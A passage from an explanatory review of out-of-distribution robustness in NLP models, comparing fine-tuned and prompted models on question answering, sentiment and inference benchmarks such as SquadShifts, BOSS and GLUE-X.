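The linear fit isn't always tight. On an adversarial version of SQuAD, where each passage contains an extra sentence designed to look like an answer, the probit R² was only 0.82. Individual models can also fall far from the line under natural shifts. One XLNet model, the best on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points on the New York Times set, while the related XLNet-123 had no such drop. The drop remained after Miller and colleagues standardised the punctuation.

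They also tested models from a 2019 competition whose entrants had trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. The best of these, Delphi, was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon. Many of the others were on the line, so extra labelled data can help but often doesn't.

### From 100 models to 350

Miller and colleagues had tested only models fine-tuned on SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions, sometimes with additional data. By 2022 there were many other ways to use a language model, and Awadalla and colleagues compared them. They tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). SQuAD is the reference test. The 15 shifted tests are the four SquadShifts sets and eleven from the 2019 competition's collection, which the table lists.

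| Dataset | What the questions are about | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | CNN articles | 4,212 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, with pages found through Bing | 7,785 |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* clues, with text from Google results | 16,980 |
| NaturalQuestions | Google searches, with Wikipedia pages | 12,836 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,904 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 1,503 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 1,501 |
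| RACE | English exams from China | 674 |
| TextbookQA | Middle-school science textbooks | 1,503 |
| BioASQ | Medical articles | 1,504 |
| RelationExtraction | Facts from a knowledge base | 2,948 |

These eleven datasets are less carefully controlled than SquadShifts because their creators collected questions in different ways, but they cover a much wider range of shifts. A program generated the RelationExtraction samples, so the word "natural" applies to them only loosely.

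The main figure plots average F1 on the 15 other datasets against F1 on SQuAD, with both axes on logit scales. Nearly every model is below the diagonal, meaning its average F1 on the other datasets is lower than its F1 on SQuAD. The baseline for effective robustness is the line through the fully fine-tuned models.

### What leaves a model on the line

Architecture makes no visible difference to the trend the models follow. Awadalla and colleagues tested encoder-only models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process a whole text at once; decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which process text from left to right and predict the next word; and encoder-decoder models such as T5, which process the input with one part and generate the output with the other. They fine-tuned all three kinds with a span-prediction head, a small added layer that marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends.

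Awadalla and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the BERT family and within the GPT-2 family, to hold architecture and pre-training corpus fixed. Larger models scored higher, but effective robustness had no strong relationship with the number of parameters.

Models trained with parameter-efficient tuning were neither more nor less robust than models with every weight retrained. Parameter-efficient methods freeze nearly all of a model's weights and train a small addition. Adapters are small extra layers, prefix tuning learns vectors that go in front of the input, and LoRA learns compact corrections to the existing weights. These methods were a more promising way to improve robustness because they keep most of the pre-trained model intact, which might preserve more of its general ability. What a model learns from SQuAD seems to affect its robustness more than how many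 of its weights change.

Awadalla and colleagues also tested two training methods intended to improve robustness. FreeLB trains the model on numerical representations of the input words that have been shifted in directions that make the task harder. RXF adds small random noise to the representations and penalises the model if its output changes much. Neither method helped noticeably on the 15 shifts. Earlier evaluations of these methods had compared only a few models and had not tested question answering extensively, so they may still work elsewhere. The result resembles the one for ImageNet, where training against artificial distortions did little to help with natural shifts.

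Random differences between fine-tuning runs have little effect on average effective robustness. Six RoBERTa-Large models, fine-tuned with different random starting values and data orders, had almost identical averages. This is reassuring because most of the fully fine-tuned models in the plot were fine-tuned only once.

### What moves a model above it

Models used zero-shot or given one or four solved SQuAD examples in the prompt follow a trend well above that of the fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model beats the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, yet the two score about the same on the other 15 datasets.

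The effect of fine-tuning on a few examples depends on how the model produces its answer. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned models on random samples of 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 1,024 SQuAD questions. Models with a span-prediction head stayed near the ordinary trend. Models that wrote out their answers as text, which the researchers call prompt fine-tuning, were more robust. A likely reason is that the span-prediction head starts with random weights and learns only from SQuAD, whereas a model that writes its answer is still doing what it did in pre-training.

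GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, the two largest few-shot models at over a billion parameters each, were further above the line than the others. Size, architecture and better zero-shot ability are all possible explanations.

As they saw more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, their SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell. Effective robustness can fall even when a model improves on both tests. For example, a model might improve from 60% to 80% on the reference test and from 55% to 68% on the shifted one. Under the invented baseline from earlier, with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.6, its predicted score on the shifted test rises from 44.1% to 65.6%, so its effective robustness falls from 10.9 points to 2.4. The extra examples teach some general reading skill and also a good deal about SQuAD in particular.

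Models fine-tuned on SQuAD learn, among other things, how long its answers are. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (Sengupta, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured the answers such models gave in other fields.

| Test | Average correct answer | BERT's answers | RoBERTa's answers | BERT F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 19 characters | 18 | 18 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
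| Film plots (DuoRC) | 14 | 15 | 14 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| Covid-19 research | 93 | 29 | 26 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| Legal contracts | 120 | 34 | 20 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Technical support | 157 | 18 | 27 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

Both models match SQuAD's answer length almost perfectly, but they also keep their answers short when a contract question calls for a whole clause. RoBERTa is the better model on SQuAD and on film plots, where answers are about as short, but the worse one on the other three datasets. A model that has never trained on SQuAD has not learned to keep its answers this short. Training on SQuAD over-specialises a model in the same way that fine-tuning on ImageNet over-specialised CLIP, which erased much of CLIP's advantage.

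### How much of the gap is wording?

Part of the zero-shot advantage may come from the F1 metric, which penalises extra words. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD learns to give short answers such as "baseball", while a prompted model may reply "His family could fill a baseball team", which is correct but scores 0.29. The penalty lowers the prompted model's scores on both SQuAD and the shifted tests, which can look like robustness.

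Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 90% on the reference test and 79.9% on the shifted one, which puts it exactly on the invented baseline. A second model finds the same answers but adds extra words, which lower its score on each test by 30%, to 63% and 55.9%. For a model that scores 63% on the reference test, the baseline predicts 47.0% on the shifted one, so the second model has an effective robustness of 8.9 points even though it is no better at finding answers.

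Penalties of this size do occur. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question: How do Large Language Models perform on the Question Answering tasks?*, prompted Llama 3.1 70B with questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that adds questions the passage doesn't answer. On the answerable questions, Llama scored 65.8 on F1 but only 32.6 on exact match, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 81.4 and 76.5. Llama's exact-match score rose sharply when answers were allowed to differ from the reference by eight to ten characters, which means that many of the answers marked wrong were close to the reference.

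Wording probably doesn't explain all of the 2022 results. The in-context models saw the expected style of answer in their prompts, and Awadalla and colleagues cut off every generated answer at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The best in-context model and the best fine-tuned model also tied in raw F1 on the 15 shifted sets, and wordiness could only have lowered the in-context model's score. But the height of the upper trend above the baseline probably overestimates how much better these models cope with new text.

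### Datasets that break the pattern

Awadalla and colleagues also plotted each of the 15 datasets separately, because an average can hide differences between them. All but three of the plots looked like the average.

On the new Wikipedia questions, every model was about as accurate as on the original ones. Fine-tuned models lose so little accuracy there that zero-shot models have almost no room to be more robust. Results on ImageNetV2 were similarly uninformative about the source of CLIP's training images.

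On SearchQA the line for fine-tuned models is flatter, so progress on SQuAD brings less progress there. Most zero-shot and in-context models also lose their advantage, but two of the largest, GPT-J and OPT 175B, keep it. The loss may be partly because Awadalla and colleagues kept only the first 200 tokens of each test passage for in-context learning, and SearchQA's passages are strings of search results in which the answer may come later. They mention no such cut for zero-shot use, though, so truncation can't fully explain the loss.

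SearchQA may be an unusual test. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked SQuAD-trained models by how much they depend on five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to the question's words in the passage. They compared this ranking with the rankings from different OOD tests, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.70 for SQuAD itself, but 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that formatting is the cause, since SearchQA passages contain markers between search results, and a test may measure how well a model handles those markers.

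Their results also suggest that some of the agreement between tests, seen in the straight lines, may come from shared shortcuts rather than reading skill. Models they trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. If two datasets reward the same shortcut, a model that uses it will score well on both. The average of their five OOD tests reached 0.76, less than TriviaQA alone, so averaging over many datasets doesn't remove the problem.

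Scores on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic with facts from the passage, rise nonlinearly with SQuAD scores. They improve little until a model reaches about 70 F1 on SQuAD, then rise quickly. A line fitted to the weaker models would have badly underestimated the stronger models' DROP scores.

### Set against the image results

Awadalla and colleagues call their trends analogous to those in vision and suggest a shared mechanism. The comparison is fair for the straight-line trend. The probit fits on SquadShifts, with R² between 0.94 and 0.99, are about as good as those for many ImageNet shifts, and both fields have exceptions. However, the line describes models adapted to the task in the same way. A SQuAD score predicts much less if we don't know whether the model was fine-tuned or prompted.

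The claim about model design is well supported, at least for fine-tuned models. BiDAF, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 are as varied as most of the image classifiers on the ImageNet line.

The analogy with vision-language models is weakest on the effect of the training corpus, because nobody varied the corpus alone, as experimenters had with CLIP. BERT, GPT-2, T5 and OPT learned from different text and fall on the same line after fine-tuning on SQuAD, but fine-tuning may have erased any differences. Models that used in-context learning are better evidence because they weren't fine-tuned. They also come from several corpora and follow roughly one trend, so the corpus may matter less than it does for CLIP. This evidence is still weak, because those corpora overlap and the models also differ in size.

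In the few-shot results, GPT-2 XL's effective robustness changes between when it is given 16 SQuAD questions and when it is given 1,024, even though its pre-training corpus is the same. So a model's effective robustness, meaning its height above the line, doesn't depend only on its pre-training corpus.

### One reference test, and models from 2022

SQuAD is the only reference test in both studies, and Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that a training set made from Wikipedia may not be the best choice for a model that has to work on other text. A model fine-tuned on film plots might do better on Reddit posts and worse on medical articles. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared how 32 benchmarks rank 20 modelling approaches. They found that benchmarks written by people mostly agree, even when their passages and questions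 are very different. This is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns which approach is better, not how far a given model's score falls on unfamiliar text.

The largest model in the 2022 testbed is OPT 175B, and none of the 350 is a chat model of the kind most people now use. No one appears to have repeated the full comparison with newer models. The closest study is *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which fine-tunes Llama 2, two models derived from it, and older models on SQuAD, and again finds that they fall on a single line on SquadShifts.

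Smaller studies suggest that the contrast between fine-tuned and prompted models still holds. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024), Llama 2 models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples usually beat the original model with in-context examples, as long as the test came from the same domain as the training data. Fischer and colleagues found that their fine-tuned RoBERTa beat Llama 3.1 70B on SQuAD 2.0, with an F1 of 82.4 against 73.7, but Llama beat every fine-tuned model on three of five other question-answering datasets. They tested only one prompted model and three fine-tuned ones, which is too few to fit a trend line.

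Prompted models are also more accurate on some text than on other text. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested eight models whose training data is public on later versions of passages from SQuAD and five other datasets. The passages came from Wikipedia's edit history, and only versions that still contained the answer were kept. Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the versions in a model's pre-training corpus. For one 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 71.1% to 12.5%.

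That last figure is below chance, partly because Wu and colleagues had removed every question the model could answer without the passage. On yes-or-no questions, that leaves the ones the model gets wrong without the passage. The decline was much smaller on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Human accuracy on the four datasets they checked did not fall consistently as passages changed, so the edits hadn't made the questions unanswerable. These models had never been fine-tuned on SQuAD, but they still did best on passages close to ones they had already read.

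## Sentiment, inference and other tasks: results that vary by dataset

In question answering, models fine-tuned on SQuAD followed one trend on most other datasets, regardless of model size or architecture, and prompted models scored above that trend. Researchers who tried other tasks in 2022 and 2023 found that the pattern varies by task, and sometimes between two datasets for the same task.

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model labels a text, such as a film review, as positive, negative or sometimes neutral. In natural language inference, the task is to determine whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is performing", contradicts "The stage is empty" and neither entails nor contradicts "The man is famous". The two standard inference datasets are SNLI, whose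 premises are photo captions, and MNLI, whose premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English.

### Are models that need fewer examples more robust?

CLIP and the prompted question-answering models had seen little or no labelled data from the source of the reference test. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked whether less exposure to such data generally makes a model more robust.

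A model is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer labelled ID examples to reach a given ID accuracy. A model that reaches 85% with 500 reviews is more sample-efficient than one that needs 10,000. It may plausibly be more robust too, because it has had less chance to learn patterns specific to the dataset. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" happens to be associated with contradiction, and a model can learn that association only from SNLI examples.

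A fair test needs models with equal ID accuracy, which are hard to produce. Liu and colleagues instead trained each model on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results. This gave them two curves per model, one of ID accuracy against the number of training examples and one of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. They chose training settings separately for each model and sample size, because settings that suit 100,000 examples may not suit 100.

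Researchers tried three ways of making models more sample-efficient, on 14 datasets covering inference, sentiment and question answering. All three improved sample efficiency, but their effect on average robustness was much less consistent.

| Change to the model | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a prompt | Higher, up to about 1,000 examples | Higher, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |
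| Larger model | No change | Higher | No change |
| More pre-training text | Higher | Higher | No change |

Fine-tuning with a prompt turns the task into filling a blank. The developer might add "It was ___" to the end of a review and train the model to prefer "great" for positive reviews and "terrible" for negative ones. BERT was pretrained to fill blanks, so it needs few examples. With larger training sets, ordinary fine-tuning matched prompting in both sample efficiency and robustness, much as Awadalla and colleagues had found for question answering. The average result did not hold for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, where prompts made no difference to robustness even with few examples.

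### Zero-shot models lose their advantage

Liu and colleagues also tested BERT-Base without any labelled examples (zero-shot), along with text-davinci-001, a much larger OpenAI model. Zero-shot accuracy was on or below the trend for prompt-tuned BERT.

This conflicts with the question-answering results less than it seems, because the baselines differ. Awadalla and colleagues compared zero-shot models with fully fine-tuned ones, while Liu and colleagues compared them with models tuned on a few examples. These few-example models are more robust than usual, so a zero-shot model could be above the trend for fully fine-tuned models and still be on the trend for these.

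That doesn't explain the zero-shot results below the upper trend, but the scoring might. A model choosing from a fixed set of labels can't give the wordy answers that can make a prompted model look robust under F1. A weak model also has little room to be robust on classification. With two equally common labels, guessing gets about 50% on any test, so all the trends are close together near 50% accuracy.

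*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested three Mistral models and Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. Even very large models had poor zero-shot accuracy on four of the five inference datasets, but a single solved example improved it substantially. Probably the models already had much of the ability, and the example showed what kind of answer the task required.

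### Larger models and more text

To test the effect of size, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT models, from Tiny with two layers to Large with 24. The larger models were more accurate but no more robust on inference and question answering, which supports the model-design claim. The claim does not hold for every task, however, because the larger models were clearly more robust on sentiment. Even there, BERT-Large was no more robust than BERT-Base until it reached about 92% accuracy on IMDb, a set of long film reviews. Liu and colleagues suggest that BERT-Large trains unreliably on fewer than 1,000 examples.

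One pair of sentiment datasets gave the opposite result. Liu and colleagues trained models on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and tested them on IMDb. The larger models did better than smaller ones on SST-2 but not on IMDb, so their effective robustness fell.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to text length. A model trained on single sentences has not been trained to classify long reviews, and a larger model does not learn to do so from single sentences either. Length may not be the whole explanation, though. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added 15 OOD datasets to eight standard language tasks, and its sentiment models were also trained on SST-2. BERT-Large beat BERT-Base by only 0.6 points on SST-2, but by 2.1 points on average across IMDb and three collections of customer reviews. BERT-Base could still have beaten BERT-Large on IMDb itself, but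 larger models trained on SST-2 do not generally do poorly on other reviews.

Liu and colleagues compared RoBERTa models pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Models pre-trained on more tokens were more robust on inference and sentiment. On question answering, average robustness did not change, but it rose on BioASQ, whose questions are about medical articles.

By contrast, ImageNet classifiers and CLIP models stayed on their lines when researchers cut the training data at random. One possible reason for the difference is that many ordinary words appear only a few times in 10 million tokens of text. If so, the effect should fade with larger corpora, and even a billion tokens is tiny by current standards. The experiment varied only the amount of text, so it doesn't show whether equally large corpora from different sources would put models on different lines.

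### Choosing datasets for BOSS

The following year, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that most existing tests were too easy and that researchers had picked them without a common method. They built BOSS, a collection of 20 datasets for five tasks. Each task has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets, which they chose by three rules:

1. The ID dataset should be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task properly from it.
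2. The OOD datasets should come from different sources and differ in content from the ID dataset and from one another. Yuan and colleagues measured this with SimCSE, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers and scores their similarity, with 100 for a dataset compared with itself.
3. The shift should be hard, meaning that a model trained on the ID dataset should lose a lot of accuracy on the OOD one.

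For sentiment, the ID dataset is Amazon reviews, chosen because it is very large and covers 29 kinds of product. A T5-large model trained on it scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb, so IMDb failed the third rule. DynaSent, built partly by looking for sentences that models misjudge, met the rule easily, since the same model scored only 47.4% on it. Guessing among the three labels would get about 33%.

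The table lists the datasets Yuan and colleagues chose, with a fine-tuned model's score on each. The last column gives the shape of the relationship between ID and OOD scores. Scores for name recognition and question answering are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews, 90.9 | DynaSent, 47.4; SemEval, 49.9; SST, 75.2 | Straight |
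| Detecting toxic comments | Civil Comments, 87.2 | AdvCivil, 57.5; Implicit Hate, 63.8; ToxiGen, 68.8 | Straight, but falling on AdvCivil |
| Inference | MNLI, 89.4 | ANLI, 36.2; ContractNLI, 37.1; WANLI, 63.3 | V |
| Finding names in text | Few-NERD, 79.9 | CoNLL, 69.1; E-NER, 48.0; WNUT, 45.5 | Straight |
| Question answering | SQuAD, 93.1 | AdvQA, 51.2; NewsQA, 63.8; SearchQA, 37.5 | Bent line |

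### Straight lines, bends and a V

To get a wide range of ID scores to plot, Yuan and colleagues used small, base and large versions of T5 (or of DeBERTa, for finding names) and varied the length of training, the number of examples and the share of weights they trained. Many points on their plots therefore represent the same model at different stages of training, whereas Miller and Awadalla had mostly compared finished models.

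The straight lines differ from one another. On Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, poorly trained models do better on the OOD test than on the ID test, and the order reverses as they improve. Each sentiment plot has two rising lines. The shallower one mainly fits the small T5, and the steeper one, which starts at around 85% ID accuracy, fits the base and large versions. Yuan and colleagues count this as a single straight pattern, but it could also mean that model size changes the trend on sentiment, as Liu and colleagues found with BERT.

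In question answering, as SQuAD scores improve, out-of-distribution scores rise slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on SQuAD and later learn to find the answer by reading the passage. The change in slope is sharpest for SearchQA.

At least part of the apparent turning point may come from the axes, however. Yuan and colleagues plotted plain scores, and a trend that is straight on logit axes can look bent on plain ones. Suppose the trend is a straight line with a slope of 1 on logit axes, and it passes through the fine-tuned model's final scores of 93.1 on SQuAD and 37.5 on SearchQA. As the SQuAD score rose from 60 to 80, the SearchQA score would rise by 9 points, from 6 to 15. It would then rise by another 22 points over the last 13 points on SQuAD. On plain axes that would look like a turning point,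 even though the model had not started to learn in a new way.

On all three inference datasets, OOD accuracy first falls as MNLI accuracy rises, then recovers. Changing the axes cannot produce this V shape from a rising line. To explain it, Yuan and colleagues borrow an idea from research on model size, where medium-sized models sometimes do worse than both small and large ones. They suppose that MNLI contains an easier "distractor" task as well as the real one. When the hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words, the right answer is usually entailment, so a model that learns to count shared words improves on MNLI. ANLI's writers worked in rounds to find examples that fooled existing models, and the shortcut tends to give the wrong answer on those examples. On this account, ANLI accuracy falls until the model starts to learn the real task, and then both scores rise.

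The explanation is reasonable, but the V on ANLI is small. The plotted accuracies all lie between 28% and 38%, dipping a little below the 33% or so expected from guessing among three labels and ending a little above it. The dip below chance suggests that something is misleading the models, but it is little evidence of what happens once a model can do the task.

A simpler explanation for the results on ContractNLI and AdvCivil may be that their labels are unevenly distributed. T0-3B and T5-3B both scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI when prompted without examples, as they would if both gave every contract the same label and 46.29% of the contracts had that label. T5-3B scored 11.24% after fine-tuning on five examples, possibly because it then favoured a rarer label. If so, the V could partly reflect which label a model happens to prefer early in training.

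On AdvCivil, OOD accuracy falls steadily as accuracy on Civil Comments rises. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments, and they suggest that models increasingly rely on cues that these changes remove. But the prompted T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B with solved examples scored 89.7% and 20.2%. If about 90% of Civil Comments are harmless and about 80% of AdvCivil is toxic, a model that labels nearly every comment toxic would score like T0-3B, and one that labels nearly every comment harmless would score like LLaMA-7B. A model that shifted from labeling most comments toxic to labeling most harmless would therefore gain accuracy on Civil Comments and lose it on AdvCivil, even if it learned nothing about toxicity.

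Yuan and colleagues also removed outliers by hand to make the fits clearer, so it is harder to judge how well any of the shapes describes the data.

### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

BOSS was also used to compare small fine-tuned models with three larger models that received only a prompt: LLaMA-7B from Meta, and text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo from OpenAI. Each prompt included solved examples from the ID dataset. The table gives some of the results.

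| Test | Fine-tuned small model | LLaMA-7B | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (ID) | 90.9 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| SST | 75.2 | 59.1 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| MNLI (ID) | 89.4 | 39.8 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 33.5 | 50.9 | 49.5 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| Few-NERD (ID) | 79.9 | 0.6 | 48.6 | 40.2 |
| CoNLL | 69.1 | 0.7 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
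| SQuAD (ID) | 93.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| NewsQA | 63.8 | 44.2 | 54.8 | 50.4 |
| SearchQA | 37.5 | 43.8 | 69.6 | 64.1 |

The fine-tuned models beat both OpenAI models on every ID dataset, often by a wide margin. On the 15 OOD datasets, text-davinci-003, the best of the three large prompted models, beats the small fine-tuned models on nine, and gpt-3.5-turbo beats them on seven. This advantage is less general than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they recommend large prompted models for OOD data.

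The model text-davinci-003 wins on all four of the adversarial OOD datasets, which were designed to make models fail (DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdvQA). It wins on only four of the nine datasets that consist mainly of ordinary human text, and on one of the two machine-generated datasets, ToxiGen and WANLI. Much of the apparent advantage of prompting may therefore come from tests that exploit weaknesses specific to fine-tuned models.

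A prompted model can have lower raw accuracy than a fine-tuned model without being less robust. On CoNLL, text-davinci-003 scores 12 points below the fine-tuned model. But it scores higher on CoNLL than on its ID dataset, while fine-tuned models tend to score lower. Text-davinci-003 therefore has high effective robustness on CoNLL, although the fine-tuned model is still the better choice for finding names in news reports.

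Solved examples from the OOD dataset rarely helped more than ID examples, except in question answering, where they may have shown the models what length and style of answer to give. Yuan and colleagues also tried five methods meant to make fine-tuned models more robust, but none helped consistently within any one task. FreeLB did best, with gains on over half the datasets, though it had not noticeably helped in the question-answering testbed.

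All of this assumes that the large models were not trained on the OOD datasets. Most of these datasets had been public for years, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included some of them.

### Are these shifts natural?

Choosing tests for their large accuracy drops is useful for finding weaknesses. It is less useful for learning how well one test score predicts another on ordinary text, because it excludes the pairs of tests where accuracy dropped little.

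*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates three kinds of OOD data that BOSS partly mixes. Natural domain shifts come from existing text in another genre or by other writers. Debiased datasets remove a known shortcut, for example by pairing sentences that share most of their words but contradict each other. Adversarial examples are texts altered to make a model fail. Only the natural shifts resemble those that image classifiers faced on ObjectNet or SQuAD models faced on Amazon reviews.

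Yuan and colleagues looked for adversarial datasets and made an exception to their second rule to include them. AdvQA has a similarity of 96 to SQuAD, and AdvCivil has a similarity of 95 to Civil Comments, but they kept both because people had made them from the in-distribution data. SquadShifts, a natural shift, has a similarity of only 43 to SQuAD, the lowest of all the candidates. They dropped it as the least challenging because the fine-tuned model scored 89.0 on it.

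The choice of datasets had a large effect on the inference results. The MNLI model averages 45.5% on the three datasets in BOSS and 76.0% on the four candidates that Yuan and colleagues left out, although two of those four have only two labels, which makes the right answer easier to guess.

GLUE-X tests MNLI models on less demanding OOD data: SNLI, a set of simple sentence pairs called SICK, and MNLI's own test on unfamiliar genres. Yang and colleagues found a mostly linear relationship between ID and OOD performance across their tasks. On MNLI, the scores they published for 19 models give a correlation of 0.98 between ID and OOD accuracy. For example, GPT-2 scores 82.6% on MNLI and 69.7% on the OOD sets, and XLNet-large scores 89.5% and 77.6%.

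These results conflict with the V less than they seem to, because all 19 models score above 80% on MNLI, where the OOD scores in BOSS also rise. The falling part of the V comes from models that have barely learned the task, and few people would use those models.

ID scores also predict OOD scores poorly in GLUE-X's paraphrase detection task, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. For models trained on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs from the news, Yang and colleagues describe the relationship between ID and OOD scores as inverse in one passage and extremely weak in another. Their published scores give a positive correlation of about 0.6, but ID scores still rank some models in the wrong order. T5-small is three points behind RoBERTa-large on MRPC but six points ahead on the OOD data.

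Yang and colleagues also asked people to label the OOD datasets after seeing a few ID examples. The human average fell from 87.1 on ID data to 80.1 on OOD, while the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. Perhaps half of the model's drop therefore reflects harder or noisier questions rather than a lack of robustness.

For a broader check, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 pairs of training and test sets from recent papers and fine-tuned 19 models on the training sets, in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. On 14 of the out-of-distribution (OOD) pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on the in-distribution test and lost no more than three points on the OOD test. Every pair with OOD accuracy below 44% used a challenge set, a test designed to be difficult. Gupta and colleagues warn that such sets may not represent ordinary changes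 of genre.

Ordinary text can also cause large drops, so the objection has limits. In BOSS, the model for finding names loses over 30 points on both legal documents (E-NER) and social media posts (WNUT), which nobody wrote to fool a model. Gupta and colleagues found large drops on nearly all their pairs for checking factual claims and detecting paraphrases. Liu and colleagues' main results come from film and product reviews, photo captions, medical notes and similar text, so their finding that the effect of size or pre-training depends on the task doesn't rest on adversarial tests. The objection casts more doubt on the size of the typical drop in BOSS, and perhaps on the V.

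### Newer tests of inference

No newer collection that uses only natural shifts seems to cover as many tasks as BOSS. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists BOSS among tests of natural shifts, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies changes in what users ask rather than fixed pairs of datasets. The most useful recent replacements cover only inference.

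*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) uses SNLI as the ID dataset and reports results separately for standard and challenge OOD datasets. A dataset is a challenge set if a GPT-4o-mini baseline scores below 70% on it, and a standard set otherwise. The challenge sets include ANLI and WANLI, and the standard sets include MNLI and science questions. The prompted models were given a few solved examples.

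| Model | SNLI | Standard sets | Challenge sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on about 550,000 examples | 93.1% | 79.5% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 92.5% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4% | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 92.6% | 81.4% | 65.9% |

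Stacey and colleagues conclude that newer language models are far more robust than older ones such as DeBERTa. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini is 11 points ahead of DeBERTa-large on the challenge sets, but the two are level on the standard sets, so the apparent gain in robustness depends on which sets are used.

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the challenge sets for both of the newer models. On the standard sets, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by three points and Gemini's rose by two. But Gemini's accuracy on SNLI rose by ten points, so its margin over an ordinary trend probably shrank on the standard sets too. This agrees with the results for CLIP and question answering, where fine-tuning also reduced robustness.

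The challenge sets remain difficult for larger models. Madaan and colleagues found that even Llama 3.1 405B did not exceed 70% on the hardest part of ANLI. They also examined 40 examples that this model got "wrong" on MNLI, a standard set, and found that all of them were open to interpretation to some degree. In one case, 31 of 100 people had given the model's answer. Among models with high MNLI scores, a higher score may therefore partly measure agreement with one group of annotators, which should not carry over to other datasets.

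A model's advantage on one OOD dataset may also say little about the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 or fewer examples from SNLI or MNLI, and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other inference datasets. Accuracy on any two of these datasets will usually rise together, simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove that effect, they proceeded in three steps:

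1. For each OOD dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy over the course of training.
2. They subtracted the prediction from the actual OOD accuracy at each point. The remainder is a form of effective robustness, with the model's own training run as the baseline.
3. They calculated the correlation between the remainders for each pair of OOD datasets.

Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, whereas most would be positive if robustness were a general quality. The sign could also differ between models for the same pair of datasets. Using larger models or a different training set did not make the pattern more consistent.

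The finished models differ in the same uneven way, so no single number for robustness could describe both. After training on SNLI, OLMo 2 32B scores 98.0% on it and OPT 30B scores 96.1%. OLMo scores 20 points higher than OPT on PAWS, which pairs sentences that share nearly all their words, but 16 points lower on SciTail, which is about school science.

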